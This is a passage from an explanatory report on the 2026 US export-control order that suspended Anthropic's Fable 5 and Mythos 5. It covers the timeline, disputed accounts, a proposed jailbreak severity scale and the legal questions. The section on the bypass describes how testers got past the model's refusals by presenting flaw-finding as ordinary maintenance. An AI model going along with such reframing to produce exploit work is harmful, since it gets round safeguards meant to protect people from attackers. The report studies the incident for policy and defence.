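| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

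The last figure comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in which Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models before K3.1 Pro's weights were public. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December it judged that its newer estimate of 4 to 7 months had broadly held.

Based on these figures, if nobody else offers the capability, a permanent withdrawal would keep it scarce for roughly the length of the gap, minus the time the model has already been public.

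| When the developer withdraws the model | If open-weight models are 4 months behind | If they are 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 week | Almost 4 months | Almost 7 months |
| After 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| After 6 months | No time | 1 month |

The dates for Mythos 5 offer a check on how much time a withdrawal gains. Anthropic launched the model on June 9, and Moonshot published the weights of a comparable model 148 days later. If Anthropic had permanently withdrawn Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, a week after launch, attackers would have waited about 20 weeks for an open-weight equivalent. If it had withdrawn them three months after launch, the wait would have been eight weeks.

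A rival's hosted model may make similar capabilities available much sooner. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A hosted rival is less dangerous than an open-weight one, but anyone with a working jailbreak for it would lose little when the other model was withdrawn.

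The estimate also overstates the benefit of withdrawing a model that had good safeguards, since most attackers could not use its full abilities anyway. Removing a model for everyone also takes it away from defenders. Twenty weeks is useful to a company like Mozilla that can fix its own code, but only if it can keep using the model. A developer that wants to preserve the head start would do better to end public access and keep serving approved users.

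The best time to withdraw a model is therefore in its first weeks, when few customers depend on it and open-weight developers are furthest behind. That is also when the company has the least evidence about how serious the problem is. After six months it may know much more, but withdrawing the model would disrupt far more customers and delay attackers by a month at most. The US voluntary review before release does not cover open-weight models, so it does not lengthen that delay.

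## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic argued for hours that Fable 5 should stay available, and took it down only after the Commerce Department barred the company from serving foreign nationals without a licence. Officials blamed Anthropic for leaving a serious jailbreak unfixed, while Anthropic thought the jailbreak was too minor to justify removing anything. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it.

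### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the planned date several times and heard no objection.

That week, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and resells its models, were testing Fable 5's safeguards. They found a way to get it to do security work it was supposed to refuse, and told Anthropic. Amazon may not have been acting only on its own initiative. A Politico source cited in Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

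The finding reached senior officials on Thursday, June 11. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a White House call about something else. Officials there encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy described the jailbreak to Bessent that day, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them.

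An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to Anthropic's side, it was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. This demand was still legally a request. Officials had reportedly offered Anthropic the choice of fixing the jailbreak or withdrawing the models, but nobody can train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, so by then Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing them.

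Both models were still running when the deadline passed. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce uses these letters to notify an individual company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered any transfer of the models to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lawyers dispute whether export law applies to a model that customers only use over the internet, but the letter took effect immediately and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

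Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It knew which organisations used Mythos 5, but probably not which of their employees were foreign. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, including American citizens, whom the order did not cover. Both were offline by about 10 p.m., while the other Claude models kept running.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The model had been available for only three days, so this presumably refers to everyone with access, including people who never used it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using the model before it went offline.

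### Eighteen days of negotiation

Senior Anthropic technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. Press accounts that week said officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

On Thursday, June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and to develop a joint method for judging future jailbreaks. The same day, Chris Ciauri, Anthropic's managing director of international business, told reporters in Seoul that the company was very confident the models would return "in the coming days". Fable 5 became available again 13 days later.

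The US first eased the order on June 26, and only for Mythos 5. A second letter from Lutnick, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide the model without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts the number of approved companies and institutions at more than 100.

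Mythos 5 returned first, even though Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. That makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the models, because it could approve Mythos 5's users by name, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models and no longer required a licence for either. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own products on July 1. The other members of Project Glasswing waited longer to regain access to Mythos 5. Although the controls had ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on extending access to more American and foreign partners.

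### The officials' account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, gave the most detailed public defence of the order in a post on X the day after the shutdown. The table compares his account, and those of unnamed officials, with Anthropic's.

| Point in dispute | Sacks and other officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
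| What Amazon found | A bypass of the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos | A narrow bypass that revealed minor flaws other public models could also find |
| How much warning Anthropic had | Hours of discussion before the order | A call with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat |
| Why the model stayed up | Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety | The finding did not justify recalling a commercial model |
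| Why the government issued the order | It acted reluctantly after Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model | It probably acted on a misunderstanding |

Neither side disputes that officials asked Anthropic to take the model down and that it did not do so until the order arrived. Their accounts of the warning may also be compatible, because Anthropic already knew about Amazon's finding but says nobody had told it that the government considered the finding a national security threat. Both accounts of that Friday come largely from unnamed people with a stake in how the events are seen, and nobody has published a record of the calls.

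Sacks's post is also secondhand, which weakens it as evidence. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces its opening, in which he says he has spoken to people inside and outside government and is setting out what he believes to be true. However, his central claim that Anthropic refused matches what an official told Axios, and Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision.

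The two sides also described the order's stated reasons differently. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Reuters saw a copy in which Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. That risk would apply to any powerful model and does not explain why the government acted on that Friday.

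Some officials had wanted to restrict Mythos before Amazon found anything. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

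The administration and Anthropic had also been arguing over military use of Claude. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have allowed the Pentagon to use its models for any lawful purpose, and the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order. Even if the dispute did not cause the order, after months of conflict neither side had much reason to trust the other's judgement of a jailbreak.

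### How serious the bypass was

Amazon has not published its report. The main outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave the models some code with publicly known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems when asked directly, but did related work when the researchers presented the task as ordinary maintenance. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

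A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, but an attacker can use the same information. Moussouris thought finding and repairing flaws was exactly what defenders need from an AI model.

Anthropic tried to settle the question by giving the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model.

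Anthropic left that demonstration out of its first statement, which mentioned only a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. It later listed exploit development among the activities Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block, so the safeguards seem to have failed to block something they were meant to, even if the result was no use to an attacker who already had Haiku.

The comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were unremarkable. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it named the models, and Amazon could have contradicted it. The tests are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked. If the technique had also worked on code containing much harder flaws, Fable 5 might have found flaws that Haiku and GPT-5.5 could not. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in the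 report.

This may be why the comparison did not persuade officials. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On that view, a weaker model matching Fable 5 on an easy problem proves little. Officials worried that any bypass might give the public access to Mythos's full abilities.

Moussouris is well qualified to judge the report. She sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and served on the government's Cyber Safety Review Board. She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her, and she had spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work, so her objection to the order was not surprising. An unnamed source told Axios that administration officials saw her as a "radical Democrat"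 and that her involvement had made matters worse.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) lists signatories from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and other companies. The signatories had not read Amazon's report, so they could not confirm Moussouris's description of it. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This argument helped Anthropic, but it was in tension with the company's claim that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model. Anthropic maintains that the bypass did not reach those abilities.

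Officials' complaint that Anthropic brushed the finding aside fits a wider pattern. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers. He reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside testers but dispute how serious the findings are and decide for themselves when to fix them. His complaint is general and does not show who was right about Fable 5.

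### The reports of Chinese access

The government may have had another motive for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported, citing one unnamed person, that the government acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nolan describes the same Semafor reporting differently, saying the group was suspected of having used the jailbreak that Amazon found.

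The two versions describe different security failures. A group with access to Mythos might have stolen an account or gone through an approved organisation, and would not have needed to jailbreak Fable 5. A group using Amazon's technique would have had only what it could get from Fable 5. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos when the two discussed the jailbreak. Anthropic also said it blocks use of its products from inside China.

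An intelligence agency might well keep such a suspicion from the company, so Anthropic's reply does not disprove it. But no official has publicly confirmed it, and Lutnick cited only a risk of foreign military use, which is not evidence that anyone had already gained access. The terms on which the models returned are also inconclusive, because a list of approved organisations would help keep a foreign group away from Mythos 5, but a better classifier on Fable 5 would not.

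### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to train a new safety classifier, and reported that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Officials had reportedly wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, but they accepted one that reliably stopped a known method. The 99% figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle a variation that Amazon had not tried.

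The improvement made Fable 5 worse for some legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was wrong about the reported technique, but she was right that a fix would weaken the model for defenders. She titled a later post "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

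Requests that the classifier blocks still go to Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's tests. The classifier would therefore do little to stop an attacker using Amazon's examples, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped the request. It is much more useful if officials were right that the technique could have reached harder targets.

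The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued the order. However, strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, and this account of CAISI's view comes from the company whose product it was testing.

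Amazon also endorsed the result. Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote in the company's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's testers had helped improve the protections and that Fable 5 no longer gave adversaries "significant new security capabilities". Amazon earns money by selling access to the model, but it had also warned about the model, so its approval carries some weight.

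Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during testing.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests.
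- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

Some of this was already happening. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and it says the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The promise to report significant jailbreaks quickly addresses the events of June more directly. Officials should now hear about a finding like Amazon's from Anthropic, instead of from an investor's chief executive during an unrelated call. But the promise covers only "significant" jailbreaks, and Anthropic had judged the one Amazon found to be minor.

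DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick told Anthropic he was lifting the restrictions after it agreed to steps such as proactively detecting and addressing security risks. He did not keep a licence requirement to enforce these promises. Anthropic still had a strong reason to keep its promises, because it had just seen how quickly the department could impose restrictions again.

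### A proposed score for jailbreaks

Anthropic also proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria. One criterion is capability gain, which measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a human expert's or greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused. Another is breadth, the range of targets and types of attack the jailbreak works for. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

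The other two criteria concern how soon someone could use the jailbreak. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is highest when the technique is public or easy to guess, and zero when finding it takes months of specialist work or when a trusted reporter is keeping it secret.

The total gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy to use it is.

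Neither side has published a score for Amazon's finding. The table applies the draft to what each of them claimed in June.

| Criterion | On Anthropic's account | On the officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker public models gave the same results | At or near 4, because the bypass opened the way to Mythos's hacking abilities |
| Breadth | Not scored | High, because those abilities cover many targets and types of attack |
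| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Moderate, because the request was simple but the researchers needed several manual steps afterwards |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Low while Amazon kept the technique confidential, then at the maximum once descriptions became public |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | High or critical |

The disagreement is almost entirely about capability gain. An independent tester could test for it by using the technique on code with flaws that Mythos 5 can find but widely available models can't. If Fable 5 also found those flaws, officials were right to worry, even though Amazon's own examples were easy. If it failed or refused, Anthropic's score of zero would be much more convincing.

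Moussouris defended Anthropic by saying that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed. Under the draft rules, however, a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental ability and will take a long time to patch is a reason to raise the severity level. Moussouris's argument would therefore strengthen the officials' case, unless the capability gain were zero.

An agreed score would not have settled whether to withdraw the models on June 12, because Anthropic did not name a level at which it would withdraw one. It promised to start deploying preliminary protections immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers were using to cripple power grids or banks. The draft also does not give an outside body the final say on a score, so a developer and an agency could both follow the rules and still disagree.

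*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would give that job to the government. Published four days before the controls ended, it also uses four criteria: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working in long conversations and when the model acts independently as an agent, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people could obtain the method. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before deciding how serious it was. The response could then range from a patch to identity checks or ending public access entirely.

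That process would have tested both sides' claims about Fable 5 before anyone switched it off, if the agencies were fast enough. They would need to finish in much less than the 18 days it took to resolve this dispute, because attackers could use a dangerous bypass in the meantime. Temporary limits on access during the tests might be a reasonable compromise.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic invited comments on its draft severity scale and opened a programme for researchers to report possible jailbreaks. In late November its website still described the scale as an early draft, and no other developer or government agency appears to have formally adopted it.

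## Whether export-control law covers access to a hosted model

Export-control law governs sending things out of the country or giving them to foreigners, but a customer who uses a hosted model never receives a copy of it. The June order against Anthropic therefore depended on whether sending prompts to Fable 5 and reading its answers counted as exporting the model. Under the rules in force that month, it probably did not. The government had a better case that the rules covered access by Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the model's weights, and an arguable case that they covered particular dangerous answers. The Commerce Department lifted the order before any court ruled on it.

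### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the president control exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. These items can be physical goods, software or technology (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

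Some of the rules depend on the item. BIS keeps a control list that gives each sensitive item a classification number, which exporters use to check whether a shipment to a particular country needs a licence. Other rules depend on the customer, and a company may need a licence to send even an unlisted item to a foreign military's intelligence service, for example.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers shipments and transmissions out of the United States, as well as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Such a release is called a deemed export and counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled manufacturing instructions to a visiting engineer from India, it has exported them to India. Lawful permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons under these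 rules.

An is-informed letter imposes a licence requirement on one company without the public comment period that usually precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has regularly used such letters for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was much broader. It covered exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the letter the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

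### The four claims behind the order

Commerce does not appear to have published a full legal defence of the letter. To justify all of it, the department would have to establish four things:

1. The models are technology, or another kind of item, that the EAR control.
2. Letting a foreign person use a model "releases" it.
3. That release is an export.
4. The provisions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited allow a worldwide licence requirement by letter.

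The third claim is the easiest to establish. If using a model releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the regulations expressly define that release as an export. For users abroad, the government would need to show that Anthropic transmitted the technology out of the country.

### What kind of item a model is

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) treats a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model separately because the law may apply differently to each.

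| What the government might control | Who receives it | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Employees who work with them directly | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous outputs | The user who asks for them | Arguably, if the answer is necessary to develop or use a controlled item |
| Access to the running model | Every user | Poorly, because users get neither the weights nor the code |

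A control on the weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not its ordinary customers. Rozenshtein warned that it might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The restriction on foreign employees had the best legal basis, but it was one of the first that Lutnick dropped. On June 26 he exempted them from the requirement for Mythos 5.

It is unclear whether even the weights count as "technology". Mayer Brown points out that the statute defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using another item. A chip design qualifies because a factory needs it to make the chip. Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The EAR's definition of technology mentions "models", but that word was included in 1996 or earlier, long before AI models like these existed.

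The Biden administration had tried to remove some of this doubt in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which added model weights to the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. That decision does not invalidate the June order, because one of the provisions Lutnick cited applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the control list. But it left Lutnick without a rule establishing that model weights are subject to the EAR.

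The government could instead classify the model as software, and then it would not have to show that the model is necessary for something else. However, the deemed-export rule covers source code, the instructions that programmers write, "but not object code", the form that a computer runs. A trained model that is ready to run is closer to object code, so classifying it as software would make it harder to justify barring foreign nationals inside the United States from using it.

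### Whether use is a release

BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* says technology is released through an inspection that "reveals" the technology or source code to a foreign person, or through a spoken or written exchange of it. The wording comes from a 2016 rule, and BIS's explanation of that rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, says that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. *Get Ready Here They Come*, a law-firm article from the time, concluded that theoretical or potential access is not enough. Someone using Fable 5 sends text and gets text back, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code.

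BIS had also considered online software in three advisory opinions, which are its written answers to companies' questions. In 2009 it decided that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR. According to a presentation by the export lawyer Clif Burns (2013), BIS decided in 2011 that a cloud provider's foreign technical staff were no problem because the provider was not an exporter.

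The third opinion (BIS, 2014) is the closest to Anthropic's situation. It considered an online store whose customers use all of a program's features in the cloud "without downloading the product". Fable 5's customers also use a product that stays on someone else's servers. Morgan Lewis (2014) reported that BIS generally kept to its earlier position, because the provider does not ship or transmit any software or technology to the user.

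These opinions are strong evidence that using a program online is not an export of the program, but they don't settle whether a particular answer contains controlled technology. Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* points out that a provider remains responsible if it sends controlled software or technology itself. BIS was also thinking of ordinary programs, which do not write new technical instructions on request.

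The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, is further evidence against the government's position. It would give BIS power over "remote access" to controlled items, in addition to its existing power over exports and transfers. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). According to Mayer Brown, the bill suggests that legislators thought BIS needed more authority, whereas Lutnick assumed in his letter that the bureau already had it.

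That is a reasonable inference, but legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt rather than create a new power. The Senate sponsors wrote only that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). They were also mainly concerned with a different problem, Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

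For the same reason, the bill might not settle the question even if it passed. The House version defines remote access as a foreign person using a network to reach an item located elsewhere, which could cover a hosted model if the model is an item subject to the EAR. The Senate version defines cloud infrastructure in terms that IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes as too narrow, so it may not clearly cover a finished service such as a chatbot. As of July 30, the Senate had not yet voted on the bill, and Freshfields thought Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill.

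### The best replies for the government

The government's best argument that using a hosted model amounts to release is based on distillation. A rival that trains its own model on Claude's answers can acquire some of Claude's abilities without seeing the weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this, so it would find it hard to dismiss the risk.

Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument by comparing it to object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of that slow and difficult work does not make handing over a program a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make answering a question one. Distillation also takes far more prompts than most customers send. The risk is a good reason to cap heavy use or ban suspicious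 accounts, but not to treat a single question about a spreadsheet as an export.

The government could also cite the EAR's rules on "access information", such as passwords. BIS's *Part 734* requires authorisation to hand over a password if the sender knows that it will lead to an unauthorised release of technology or software, and this requirement does cover object code. An Anthropic login lets a customer question the model rather than copy it, so the government would still have to show that questioning a model releases it.

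Treating outputs as technology avoids that difficulty. If a Canadian engineer working in Ohio asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract, the answer has nothing to do with any controlled item. If she then gets it to explain how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation may be information necessary to develop that tool, and Anthropic has clearly released it to her. The EAR would treat that release as an export to Canada.

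This theory also explains why a jailbreak would matter to an export official. There is little to export if Fable 5's safeguards block such explanations, but every foreign user is a possible recipient if anyone can bypass them. Rozenshtein concludes that the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution against weak safeguards. Anthropic and the officials disagreed about whether the safeguards were weak enough to justify a ban.

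However, Lutnick did not rely on this theory in the letter. He restricted the models themselves, without mentioning individual outputs or naming a controlled item that they might help someone build. Harvard Law Review adds that an answer the model has not yet written may be only "potential access", which BIS says is not a release. The outputs theory would much more easily support an order blocking certain kinds of answer to foreign users than an order that also stopped those users from using the model to summarise contracts.

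Some defenders of the order argue that a government facing a serious jailbreak should stop the deemed export first and debate the technical merits afterwards, a view Loveless sets out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, grants that officials who wait for proof may act too late, because nobody can "un-export a capability" once it has spread. This is a good argument for an emergency power that skips months of public comment, but it does not show that Congress gave BIS such a power over online services.

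### Whether a letter could cover the whole world

Lutnick cited two provisions. One is section 744.22 of the EAR, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which lets BIS send a letter requiring a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. The section covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and two groups of countries under heavier restrictions. Its list of military intelligence services includes Cuban, Iranian, North Korean and Syrian ones.

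Most of Anthropic's foreign customers have nothing to do with the military users this rule covers. The government's best reply is that the rule requires only that BIS see an unacceptable risk of the item being diverted to one of those users, and doesn't say the export itself must go to a listed country. An export to Canada might therefore qualify, because a Canadian company could pass its access on to Russian military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk.

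But the rule allows a licence requirement for "specific exports", and Lutnick's letter covered every export of the two models to every foreign person. If a remote chance of diversion is enough, the list of countries hardly limits the rule, because anyone might pass something on. The government would have a stronger case if it had named particular customers or countries where it thought diversion was likely. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using this rule so broadly.

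The definition of "military-intelligence end use" is also narrow. It covers work such as developing, operating or repairing weapons and other military items in support of an armed service's intelligence branch. Using a chatbot to look for flaws in a foreign bank's software would not obviously fit. The government could rely instead on who the user is, since the rule also covers any export "for" such a branch. A different section covers civilian spy agencies.

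Under the same rule, BIS reviews licence applications with a "presumption of denial", so the licence requirement was close to a ban for most foreign users. Anthropic could not have expected to restore ordinary foreign access by applying for licences.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert said Commerce had never used this power before, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the section sets out for identifying such technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

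Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, because an is-informed letter does not go through the same process as a licence application, according to S&P Global (2026). That reasoning may hold for section 744.22, which expressly provides for such letters, but it does not explain why the process for emerging technologies did not apply. The government could argue that "interim" controls are meant to come before that process, but Kessler is not reported to have said so.

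### Other legal routes

BIS could have classified powerful models on its control list. Mayer Brown suggests a holding category, known as 0Y521, with published technical criteria for the models that concern the government. Every developer would know which models the control covered, and officials would find it harder to single out one company. But a list entry would still control only exports, reexports and transfers. It could clearly restrict the weights but would leave open whether a customer who uses the model online receives an export.

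Sanctions law covers services better than export-control law does. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the Treasury Department can restrict many kinds of transaction with foreigners, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. However, IEEPA bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers. Harvard Law Review adds that Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on information technology is no better suited, because the government designed it for imports and it requires officials to identify foreign adversaries. That category would be difficult to apply to every Canadian and British user.

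### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. It had built its product on Fable 5, and its developers include Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order and to issue a preliminary injunction blocking it while the case went on. Anthropic did not join the suit.

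According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Legion's strongest argument is probably that using a hosted model is not an export, so ECRA gave Lutnick no power to restrict it. ECRA also exempts actions taken under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so it is much harder to win by showing only that the department was hasty or gave poor reasons. Legion also argued that Fable 5 is informational material, but the limit on restricting such material is in IEEPA, and Lutnick cited provisions of ECRA and its regulations.

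Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, a week after Legion sued. The court does not appear to have ruled on the order's legality and may never do so, because judges generally won't decide a dispute over an order that is no longer in force. Legion could try to keep the case going by showing that the government is likely to impose similar controls again. That argument has some support from Kessler, who told legislators at the July hearing that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if developers do not follow the administration's voluntary process.

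The four House members had asked for a reply by June 26. They wanted to know what evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce planned similar letters to other developers. No public reply has appeared. Lutnick had not given up the legal theory by June 26. In his letter of that date partly restoring Mythos 5, he still described the access he was permitting as exports, reexports and deemed exports, according to the text published by Axios.

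Until a court or Congress settles the matter, companies have to plan for the possibility that Commerce will use this theory again. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to find out which of their tools call a frontier model automatically and which foreign employees can access it through them. Otherwise, an American firm could make a deemed export by accident, for example if its coding software switches to a newly restricted model while a foreign programmer is using it.

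## Government requests and voluntary review before release in the United States

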